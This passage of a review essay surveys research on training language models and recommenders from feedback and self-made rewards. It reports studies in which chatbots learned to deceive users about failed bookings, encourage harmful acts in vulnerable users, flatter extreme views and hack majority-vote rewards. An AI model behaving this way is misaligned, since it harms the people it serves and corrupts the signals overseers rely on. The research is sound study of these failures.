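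If the follow-up has nothing to do with the reply, the probabilities barely change. When a user asked for an email and then typed "What is 27*4?", the scores were close to zero throughout. So the method can ignore most changes of subject without a separate rule to detect them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained small open models on 14,000 real conversations people had with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. One model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test. A smaller version improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and coding problems.

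Those conversations came from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, keeping about 3% of the original. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7% on AlpacaEval and got slightly worse at the hard problems. Learning from the users' reactions mattered even more than choosing the conversations. Training the smaller model to imitate the replies in the filtered set lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%. Many of those replies came from weaker models, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

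The training used old logs, so the users were never reacting to the model being trained. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested learning from live reactions only with simulated users. After 50 interactions with a user who liked concise, casual answers, the retrained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons, and after 200 interactions it won more than 95%. In another test, the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted.

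That responsiveness makes mistakes easy to undo, but it also makes the model easy to steer. Under idealised assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a reply's total score equals the user's own hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term. Training on the scores would thus give each user more of what that user rewards, including flattery for a user who enjoys it. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-up messages may reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking replies, and that the method cannot by itself distinguish well-meant reactions from hostile ones. As one safeguard, they suggest adding written principles to the prompt that presents the follow-up, so that the model uses those principles to interpret the user's feedback.

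Developers can also write the corrections themselves. Cursor used a similar method to train Composer 2.5, a later version of its agent. When the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the developers inserted a reminder listing the available tools and trained the model towards the choice it would have made with that reminder.

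## Can training on feedback teach a system to influence the people who give it?

Suppose a news recommender earns a point whenever it correctly predicts what a reader will click. It can improve its score by learning more about its readers, or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Readers who have come to care about only one subject, for example, are very predictable. A chatbot trained on ratings can likewise raise its score by giving better answers or by making people more inclined to approve of its answers. A higher score doesn't show which of the two happened.

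In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the second route auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's incoming data that the system's own behaviour causes. On a news site, for example, readers' interests may change, or some kinds of reader may leave while others stay. Such shifts can be good. A system that warns drivers of imminent collisions should make collisions rarer, which changes its data in the way its designers want.

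### How short-sighted learners came to invest in the future

A recommender trained only on the next click isn't rewarded for making users easier to predict next week, so training shouldn't favour changing users, even if doing so would raise its score in the long run. Krueger and colleagues tested how reliable this protection is with a small game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its current and previous moves.

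| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current move but lowers the next move's reward by a full point. Constant defection therefore averages −0.5 points per move, while constant cooperation averages 0. Cooperating is like investing in users, since it gives up some reward now for more later. The researchers trained the learner on immediate reward alone, so it should have defected.

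Ordinary training usually did not produce cooperation. The researchers then added an outer loop, a second process that compares whole learners and keeps the best. This one ran many learners at once and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Cooperation then often spread, especially with large populations and frequent comparisons, although the reward was the same as before. One learning method cooperated even without an outer loop, in 10 of 30 runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, which made cooperating look more rewarding than it was. This happened only from a starting point that the researchers had set up to allow it.

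They also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its subject, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. Because the simulation included these effects by design, every recommender changed its audience to some extent. Using an outer loop to select for accuracy produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted readers' interests further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate.

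Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which repeatedly moves each learner between copies of its environment, so that the benefit of investing in one copy goes to the next learner. In the game, swapping cut cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% in one setup with few learners and very frequent comparisons. On the simulated news site, swapping made no significant difference to how much readers changed under the outer loop. The researchers think the method doesn't suit that case because the copies of the site diverge, and a recommender that fits one audience may not fit the next.

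### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test on chatbots. The test started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained for safety. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The chatbot then trained on these labels, and the updated version produced the next round of conversations.

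The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking help | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers and push the user towards it |
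| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, learned it too.

These four results involve different kinds of influence. In the booking setting, users couldn't see the error message, so a lie earned the same approval as a real booking would have. The chatbot exploited what users didn't know, without changing their preferences. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person's preferences or values. The setting with risky actions comes closest to changing the user, because the chatbot affects what the user does, which in turn raises the user's later ratings.

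### Singling out vulnerable users

At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed in users who did not. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the vulnerable users from background notes in the conversation, which might mention that a user tended to follow suggestions without question. The chatbot still targeted these users when the notes did not describe them as gullible.

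An example with invented ratings shows why the majority's ratings do little to protect a small group. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Everyone rates honest advice 6, but vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and the rest rate it 2. Encouraging everyone would earn an average of 2.14, far below the 6 for honest advice. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving everyone else honest advice would earn 6.06. If the chatbot can recognise the group, targeting it raises the average, however small the group is. But the increase here is only 0.06, so a developer who watches the average would probably notice nothing.

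Standard tests may miss the problem too. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original model on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies participants in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, how much people's beliefs and decisions change. These measures are better suited to finding manipulation, but an average over all participants could still hide behaviour that affects one person in fifty.

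### Two remedies that sometimes backfired

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. The chatbot scored better on safety tests, however, so it looked safer than it was.

The second remedy was to use a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, the judge flagged most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed the filter.

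In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings. It learned instead to discourage users from booking, such as by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A judge is less likely to object to that question than to a false confirmation. Users still gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so training still rewarded other ways to avoid those ratings.

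The chatbot's written reasoning did not help much in finding the problem either. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### What simulated users can show

Experiments with simulated users can show what training does with a given pattern of ratings, but not how many real people rate that way. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail and for risky actions to reliably lead to happier users. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how common it is.

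Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, measured how far simulated users differ from real ones. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models without knowing which was which, then had GPT-4o play each of those people in the same experiment. As a group, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real ones, but they chose the favourite of the person they were imitating only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People weren't perfectly consistent themselves, but the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of cases.

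When a real user became more flattering or agreeable, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, whereas with a simulated user it became less sycophantic. A simulation could therefore miss a spiral of increasing sycophancy that occurs with real people. But the simulated users were played by GPT-4o following a description of each person, and newer simulators that learn from real conversations may do better.

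### Evidence from real users

*PRISM-X* also shows the effect of one round of training on real ratings. Two of its four models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained on ratings that 1,500 people, including these 530, had given two years earlier. Participants comparing the models' first replies chose one of these two 60.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Training had also raised the models' sycophancy by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and their tendency to act like a friend by 0.63. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait. Multiplying each increase by the associated rise in ratings gives about 1.1 points out of 100 for sycophancy, 0.7 for acting like a friend, and 2.2 for more specific answers. These are correlations, but they suggest that the models improved their ratings both by serving people better and by flattering them more.

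*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that tested whether a friendlier manner changes people over time. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of a chatbot, which they talked to each weekday for four weeks. Some versions sought a relationship with the user and others avoided one. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

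Users' attachment, however, grew. Over the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster than in the other group. The researchers found no clear benefit to mental or social health. Ratings from a first session would therefore have overstated how much people would enjoy the chatbot a month later and missed their growing attachment. Shorter contact can also affect behaviour. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people for five days and found that personalised models changed how they sought advice and shared information.

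Together, these experiments show that ratings can favour a trait and that the trait can change people. None retrained a model on the reactions of people it had already changed, so they do not show a system learning to change people because doing so is rewarded.

### Penalising changes in preference

Developers could try to predict such changes before releasing a system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do this for recommenders. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it learns to infer users' preferences and how these change. They then simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a new recommender.

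One method for identifying suspicious changes in a user's preferences compares them with the user's initial preferences and with those the user would develop if recommendations were random, which are used to approximate natural change. A recommender penalised for suspicious changes gets a higher reward when users would also have valued its recommendations under these baseline preferences.

The table shows results for simulated users. Each number is the total value of the chosen items, judged by a different set of preferences.

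| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks far ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks far ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty produced the most engagement. It did this by shifting users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable, and its recommendations had slightly negative value by the users' original standards. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

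In practice, a developer doesn't know users' true preferences and has to rely on the learned model. The penalty worked almost as well when Carroll and colleagues trained the recommender on users simulated by that model. But the learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. The researchers had also designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would be rewarded, which may not be true of every real audience.

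### Which changes are illegitimate?

This kind of penalty applies to good changes in preferences as well as bad ones. If a recommender introduces someone to jazz and they come to love it, their preferences have moved away from both baselines.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that this problem may have no general solution. In one of its examples, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it showed him some anyway, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want to see them all the time. No policy is best by the standards of both versions of Bob. Most people would side with the original Bob, but the same reward values could describe a change that most people would welcome, so we can't decide whose preferences should count from the mathematics alone.

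The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds fault with all of them. Satisfying people's preferences as they are at each moment rewards a system for making those preferences easier to satisfy. Sticking to people's initial preferences can lock them into views they would otherwise have outgrown. A stricter rule allows only policies that every version of the person would find at least as good as having no system. For Bob, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Such a cautious rule would also be a poor fit for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people.

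### Does scoring one reply at a time prevent this?

Sceptics can point out that most chatbot training doesn't reward long-term influence. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of its training method, which rates each response separately. A model trained this way isn't rewarded for making a user easier to please next month.

In Bob's case, the system loses 100 points for showing him conspiracy theories at the first step, when he still dislikes them, and gains 100 for doing so at every later step. The total is −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three, so influencing him increases the total reward only if training counts rewards over at least three steps. *MONA* (2025) deliberately uses short-sighted training as a safeguard. It trains a system only on the reward for its next action. Later consequences count only through an overseer's judgement, included in that reward, of where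 the action is likely to lead.

This is a good reason to doubt that today's chatbots have learned strategies for gradually changing their users. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, but the longer training was unstable, which makes the test weak.

A system trained to consider only its next reply can still learn to influence users, because they rate the reply after reading it. In the therapy and political settings, each conversation contained only one reply from the chatbot, yet it learned to encourage harmful desires and agree with extreme views. Ignoring later effects can even make things worse. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces trust later, and a recommender trained only on immediate clicks isn't penalized for that loss.

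Companies also improve their models outside training, by comparing versions in A/B tests and releasing the winner. This is an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that such tests usually favour versions that keep people coming back. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that users returned more often to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which made it the favourite in OpenAI's tests. Whether users return depends on the effect of many conversations, even if training scored each reply separately.

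Users can also return because the product is useful. An OpenAI spokesperson gives this explanation for the company's interest in return visits in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Choosing among a few versions is also a much weaker form of selection than repeatedly copying the best of a large population, so Krueger and colleagues' results probably overstate the effect of an occasional A/B test.

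The sceptical reply is weakest for recommenders, because many of them already train on long-term rewards. *RecoMind* (2025) compared a recommender that plans for a whole session with one that looks a single step ahead, in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. With the session planner, the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds was 15.81% higher. On the video app Kuaishou, *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) trained on the long-term value of relationships between viewers and creators, and weekly retention rose by 0.021%. Either better recommendations or changes in the viewers themselves could explain these increases.

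Chatbot training is moving in the same direction. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) builds simulated users from records of real conversations and has them rate the assistant after every turn. Training on these ratings over whole conversations worked as well as using a separate judge model and needed less than half the computing power. *MIMESIS* (2026) also trains simulated users for assistants to practise on. When training covers a whole conversation, a reply can earn credit for how the user reacts several turns later, including for any change in the user that the reply helped cause.

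## Can a language model keep improving by grading itself?

Training on users' ratings can teach a chatbot to flatter or steer the people who give them. One way to avoid this is to have the model grade its own answers instead. It can then produce as many grades as it needs at little expense. But a model that treats a false statement as true when it writes an answer will probably do the same when it grades the answer, and nobody will be there to catch the mistake.

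### Writing, scoring and retraining

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built an early version of this loop from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They first trained the model on 3,200 questions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. They accepted a grading example only if its scores ranked the answers in the same order as human annotators had.

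1. A language model writes new questions in the style of the original ones. (In the main experiments, a separate model that never changed did this step.)
2. The model being trained writes four answers to each question.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5, adding points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the software averages the results.
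4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair. If the scores are equal, the software drops the pair.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write the winner of each pair and less likely to write the loser.
6. The retrained model becomes both the writer and the judge for the next round.

Only the order of the scores matters in this scheme, so a judge can score every answer one point too high without doing harm. Giving extra credit to long answers, however, changes which answers win.

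Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which was one of the strongest models at the time. The model won 9.94% of comparisons before training on its own grades, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. It also became a better judge, and its rankings agreed more closely with people's. The model was weak by today's standards, but the experiment showed that a model could improve for at least two rounds using its own grades.

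The win rate rose for most kinds of question but not for mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows, and expected the gains to level off eventually.

### Faults in the judge

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies that found language models to be biased judges. The models tend to favour their own answers and longer answers, their verdicts can depend on the order of the answers, and they overlook false statements. A preference for length makes a one-off evaluation less accurate, but in a self-grading loop the bias grows with each round. Longer answers win more comparisons, so the model learns to write longer answers, and the next round selects the longest of those.

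Another problem is saturation, where the writer improves but the judge doesn't, and the judge eventually can't tell which of two good answers is better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that a judge that has stopped improving makes reward hacking more likely. It describes a later method, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also compares its own judgments and trains on the better ones. Meta-Rewarding also discourages long answers by choosing the shorter one when two scores are close. Another method, CREAM, gives more weight to rankings on which successive versions of the model agree. Both methods address known faults, but the model still decides what counts as a good judgment.

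Zhu and colleagues measured how accurate the grades need to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for three rounds on questions about safety and used a much stronger model, GPT-5, as the trusted grader. At the start, the model's grades matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. The researchers then reversed some of the correct grades and repeated the training.

| Agreement with GPT-5 at the start | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
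|---|---|
| 84.8% (grades left alone) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

A judge that is right almost three quarters of the time can therefore do serious damage. The tipping point was different for a smaller model, so these percentages don't apply to every model.

To find the cause of the decline, Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs with a frozen judge, keeping the first update the same. In the 72.1% case, quality then fell by another 12.8 points when the judge kept changing, but by only 0.1 when it was frozen. By subtraction, the first update on bad grades had lowered quality by about half a point. Nearly all the rest of the decline came from retraining the judge along with the writer.

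### Agreement as a reward

A question with a short final answer, such as a number, doesn't need a rubric, because the model can use a majority vote instead. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained models with this majority-vote reward. Each training step takes 16 questions and has the current model write 32 solutions to each. Every solution y then gets the reward

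r(y) = 1 if its final answer is the most common one, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 14 of the 32 solutions give the answer 12, nine give 15 and the rest give various other answers. The 14 score 1 and the other 18 score 0, and training makes the reasoning that led to 12 more likely. The update depends on how each solution's score compares with the others, so if all 32 agree, the model learns nothing from that question.

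The method works when a vote is more reliable than a single attempt. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and its mistakes are all different, the right answer will almost always win the vote. Training can then bring single attempts up to the standard of the group. If the model makes the same mistake half the time, though, the mistake will usually win. (Wrong votes often do less harm than this suggests, because many of their effects cancel.)

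Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. At its peak, the model solved about twice as many as before training. With two of the training sets, it roughly matched the peak performance of the same model trained on correct answers.

The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. The model at first improved about as fast as one trained on true answers, but its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the other model kept improving slowly. Just as accuracy fell, the reward the model gave itself jumped. After 1,200 steps, it responded to every question with a few unrelated words followed by the answer 1. Because its answers always matched each other, this behaviour earned the highest possible reward.

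Collapse can also leave the reasoning intact. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to simplify a nested fraction to m/n and add m and n. The model correctly finds 109/33 and calculates 109 + 33 = 142, but in the next sentence it gives 0 as the answer. The reward compares only final answers, so the correct working doesn't count, and 0 gets full marks as long as most of the other attempts also end in 0. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could get full marks from such a vote by answering 0 to every problem.

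*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proposes rewarding the steps of a solution as well. After each step, its method checks which of the proposed final answers is now most probable under the model. A solution gets a higher reward if its steps favour its own answer early and consistently, as the steps of correct solutions tend to do. Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.2% on a set of maths problems after this training, compared with 51.8% after training on true answers. If every attempt ends in the same answer, such as 0, the check has no other answers to compare, so the method also rewards less predictable reasoning.

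Shafayat and colleagues found three simpler ways to prevent or delay the collapse on DAPO. One is to hold back 1% of the problems, about 174, with their true answers, and stop training when accuracy on them peaks. Another is to take all the votes from the original model before training starts. This gave similar accuracy and kept training stable. The last is to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which led to no collapse in three passes through them. Agreement among the model's own answers was good enough to identify the easy problems, so this method needs no true answers. But the reward soon rose close to its maximum, which left little to learn, and the researchers say longer training could still end in collapse.

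### Why these rewards sharpen what is already there

Other methods reward the model for being confident instead of taking a vote, as entropy minimisation does for classifiers. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer. Training on this reward shifts probability towards answers the model already favours.

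He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all rewards drawn from the model itself have this effect, which they call sharpening. The argument is easiest to follow for the majority vote. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the current model, with a strength β. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If training balanced reward against penalty perfectly, the new probability would be

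p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, while a rival that starts at 35% falls to 21%, 10% and 4%. The formula is the same whether the 40% answer is right or wrong. Real training steps move the probabilities in the same direction, but not as far. A proof by He and colleagues shows that the majority answer's probability approaches 100% if the majority answer never changes and every step raises its probability.

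This explains why accuracy rises, but not why it later collapses. Suppose single attempts are right 40% of the time on average, and the majority is right on 50 of 100 questions. A model that became certain of its original majority answers would score 50% and stay there. A model that ends up answering "1" to every question must have abandoned most of those answers, which violates the proof's first assumption.

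The likely reason is that one network answers all the questions, so a change that makes an answer more common on one question can make it more common on others. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports something similar in a small model trained to answer each of 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The model mostly settled on the same letter for all of them, although a large enough bonus for varied answers could prevent this.

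He and colleagues also trained a separate copy of a small model on each of 25 maths problems, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the copy became more certain of its original answer, whether or not it was right. Of the other three copies, two changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and one changed from right to wrong. In a test with six problems that the model had got wrong, training made it more certain of its mistakes but also corrected its answers to two problems it had not trained on.

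### Different rewards, different failures

He and colleagues then trained the same model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the DAPO problems with each of five rewards. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five, but the failures looked different.

| Reward | What it favours | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Strong preferences among possible next words | Slow decline |
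| Probability | A likely answer, taken as a whole | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Little doubt about each next word | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Words that are likely on average | Repetition |

Rewarding a model for the probability of its whole answer favors short answers, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's words. If each word has a probability of 90%, a ten-word answer has a probability of 35% and a fifty-word answer 0.5%. Averaging the reward over words removes this bias, but the model can then raise its score by adding predictable text, such as a repeat of a phrase it has just written.

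The researchers tried many training settings, and nearly all ended in decline. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. They conclude that tuning changes the timing of collapse but does not prevent it. That conclusion rests mostly on small models and one set of problems, although Shafayat and colleagues saw the same decline on DAPO with a 14-billion-parameter model.

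### How much depends on the starting model

If self-made rewards amplify what a model already tends to do, the starting model should matter a lot. He et al. compared two Qwen models of the same size. One had already learned from worked examples of reasoning, and the share of its self-made rewards that were correct stayed above 80% throughout training. For the other, that share dropped to almost zero by step 200. A basic Llama model failed by step 40.

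Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They tried majority votes and self-certainty on Qwen and Llama models in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Only models with extra training in mathematics made lasting gains from majority votes. A general Qwen model improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

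The weaker models produced varied solutions. Llama's were more varied than Qwen's, but in many of its correct solutions to maths problems, the written steps didn't support the final answer. Rahman and colleagues therefore trained a basic Llama model on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning before using majority votes. This time it improved, but not when they used the same problems with only the final solutions. Adding 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the worked examples made the gain much larger. In this experiment, self-grading worked mostly because of data that the model had not produced itself.

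He and colleagues use the timing of collapse to predict which models are worth training further. They train each candidate with majority votes and record the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach this point also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. Testing all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, while the ordinary training took 6.66 billion. The test also predicted the gains better than a common alternative based on repeated attempts.

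The correlation rests on only seven models, which fall into two groups. In the fastest version of the test, three collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and four after 112 to 195, so much of the correlation may come from the gap between the groups. He et al. describe the test as needing no true answers, but it counts a reward as correct only if it matches the one the true answer would give. An operator without true answers would therefore need another sign of collapse.

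### Why small sets of questions are safer

He and colleagues trained a model with majority votes on problem sets of different sizes. The model stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. When they repeated the runs for the smaller sizes from three random starting points, the model collapsed in every run with 512 problems and in none with 32.

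The result held even when the researchers chose 32 problems on which almost every majority vote was wrong. The model became certain of those wrong answers but still improved on two separate sets of competition problems. They suggest that with so few problems, the model memorises individual answers without changing much else. After 600 steps on 32 problems, it had moved about half as far from the original model as after training on 512.

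Shafayat and colleagues have a compatible explanation. They trained a model on the 30 problems of a maths competition, without the answers, and then tested it on the same problems. The model soon gave the same answer every time it attempted a given problem, and once all attempts agree, the reward no longer changes the model. With a large set, training keeps reaching new problems on which the attempts disagree, so the reward keeps pushing the model toward agreement.

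Small sets therefore suit a model preparing for one known batch of questions, but not a deployed assistant that retrains on new questions every day, even if each day's batch is small.

### Asking the same question in other words

*Co-rewarding* presents a method meant to make it harder for a model to earn rewards by repeating a wrong answer. In the method's first version, a separate language model rewrites each problem with different wording or a different setting but the same solution. The model being trained answers both forms, and the most common answer to each serves as the label for the other. A mistake caused by the original wording earns a reward only if it is also the most common answer to the rewritten problem.

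The second version takes the vote over answers from a slow-moving teacher, like the one in CoTTA, instead of answers from the student. A sudden change in the student's answers therefore has little immediate effect on the labels. A third version combines the first two.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and the other two tests are harder.

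| Source of labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2% | 26.2% | 21.1% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 40.8% |
| Rephrased questions | 73.8% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Slow-moving teacher | 77.8% | 91.9% | 48.5% |
| Both | 79.2% | 90.5% | 49.0% |
| True answers | 83.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% |

Both ideas helped, but the teacher helped more. The version with a teacher stayed stable on both this set of problems and an easier one. The version with rephrased questions stayed stable on the easier set but still collapsed on this one. One would expect this if the same model votes on both forms of the question, because answering 0 to everything wins both votes.

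The large gains on GSM8K call for some caution because earlier work cited by He and colleagues attributes the first improvements from self-made rewards to learning the right answer format. A model that starts at 26% on school problems but 71% on harder ones probably has a formatting problem. On the two harder tests, using true answers still gave the best results.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tried a teacher that never changes. With a larger Qwen model, this lowered the GSM8K score from 94.0% to 88.4% and the AMC score from 54.4% to 51.7%, because the labels stopped improving. Sójka and colleagues found the reverse for image classifiers on long streams. The length of training may explain the difference. In *Co-rewarding*, the teacher changes fairly quickly at first and has almost stopped changing by the end of a run of a few hundred steps. A system that retrains indefinitely has no final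 step, so its operator would have to choose how fast the teacher keeps changing.

### Rewards that bring in outside information

For some tasks, a system can check an answer without relying on the model's own judgment. It can run a program against a set of tests, or check a proposed solution to an integral by comparing numerical values at a few points, even when the solution was hard to find. A proof assistant can verify each step of a formal proof. He and colleagues call these external rewards and consider them more promising for long training, because a compiler doesn't become less reliable as the model changes.

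Ordinary text can also provide a check on a model's answers. The model reasons about how an existing document continues, then earns a reward if its prediction matches the next word. Somebody else wrote that word, so the model can't raise its score by agreeing with itself.

The quality of such rewards still depends on what they check. A program can pass every test and fail on a case the tests leave out.

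He and colleagues also tested a case between the two kinds of reward, using a number puzzle called Countdown. The player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3, 5 and 9 to reach 24. The solution 3 × 5 + 9 takes some searching to find but only one line of arithmetic to check. The model checked its own solutions, and the result became the reward.

This worked much better than a confidence reward. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model found wrong solutions that passed its own checks. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the number of correctly solved puzzles kept rising. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions started above 60% and finished above 80%.

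The basic version succeeded with only one of the two prompts the researchers wrote for the checking step. Checking a sum is easier than finding it, but a model can still make mistakes in checking that a calculator would not. A calculator, compiler or proof checker is the safer judge where one can do the job, but no such tool exists for the essays and advice that Yuan and colleagues' model graded.

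## When do errors in self-made labels cancel, and when do they take over?

A model's majority votes on hard maths problems are often wrong, yet training on them at first raises accuracy about as fast as training on true answers. One reason is that most rewards can be correct even when the vote is wrong. Suppose the true answer is 12, and out of 16 attempts a model answers 15 five times, 12 twice, and a different wrong answer in each of the other nine. The vote picks 15, so the five attempts that answered 15 wrongly get a point and the two that answered 12 wrongly get none, but the other nine correctly get none. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

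In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang find a second reason by looking at batches of prompts. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and each training step changes them by the combined effect of all the prompts in a batch. With 64 or more prompts in a batch, each prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong label therefore barely affects the output on its own prompt, and it matters only if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels.

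In the first batch for one model, the vote was wrong on 76 of the prompts the researchers analysed. They estimate that the update from the votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those prompts.

### How the pushes add up

If 100 prompts each move the parameters one unit in the same direction, the total movement is 100 units. If the directions are unrelated, the movements mostly cancel and the total is only about √100 = 10 units.

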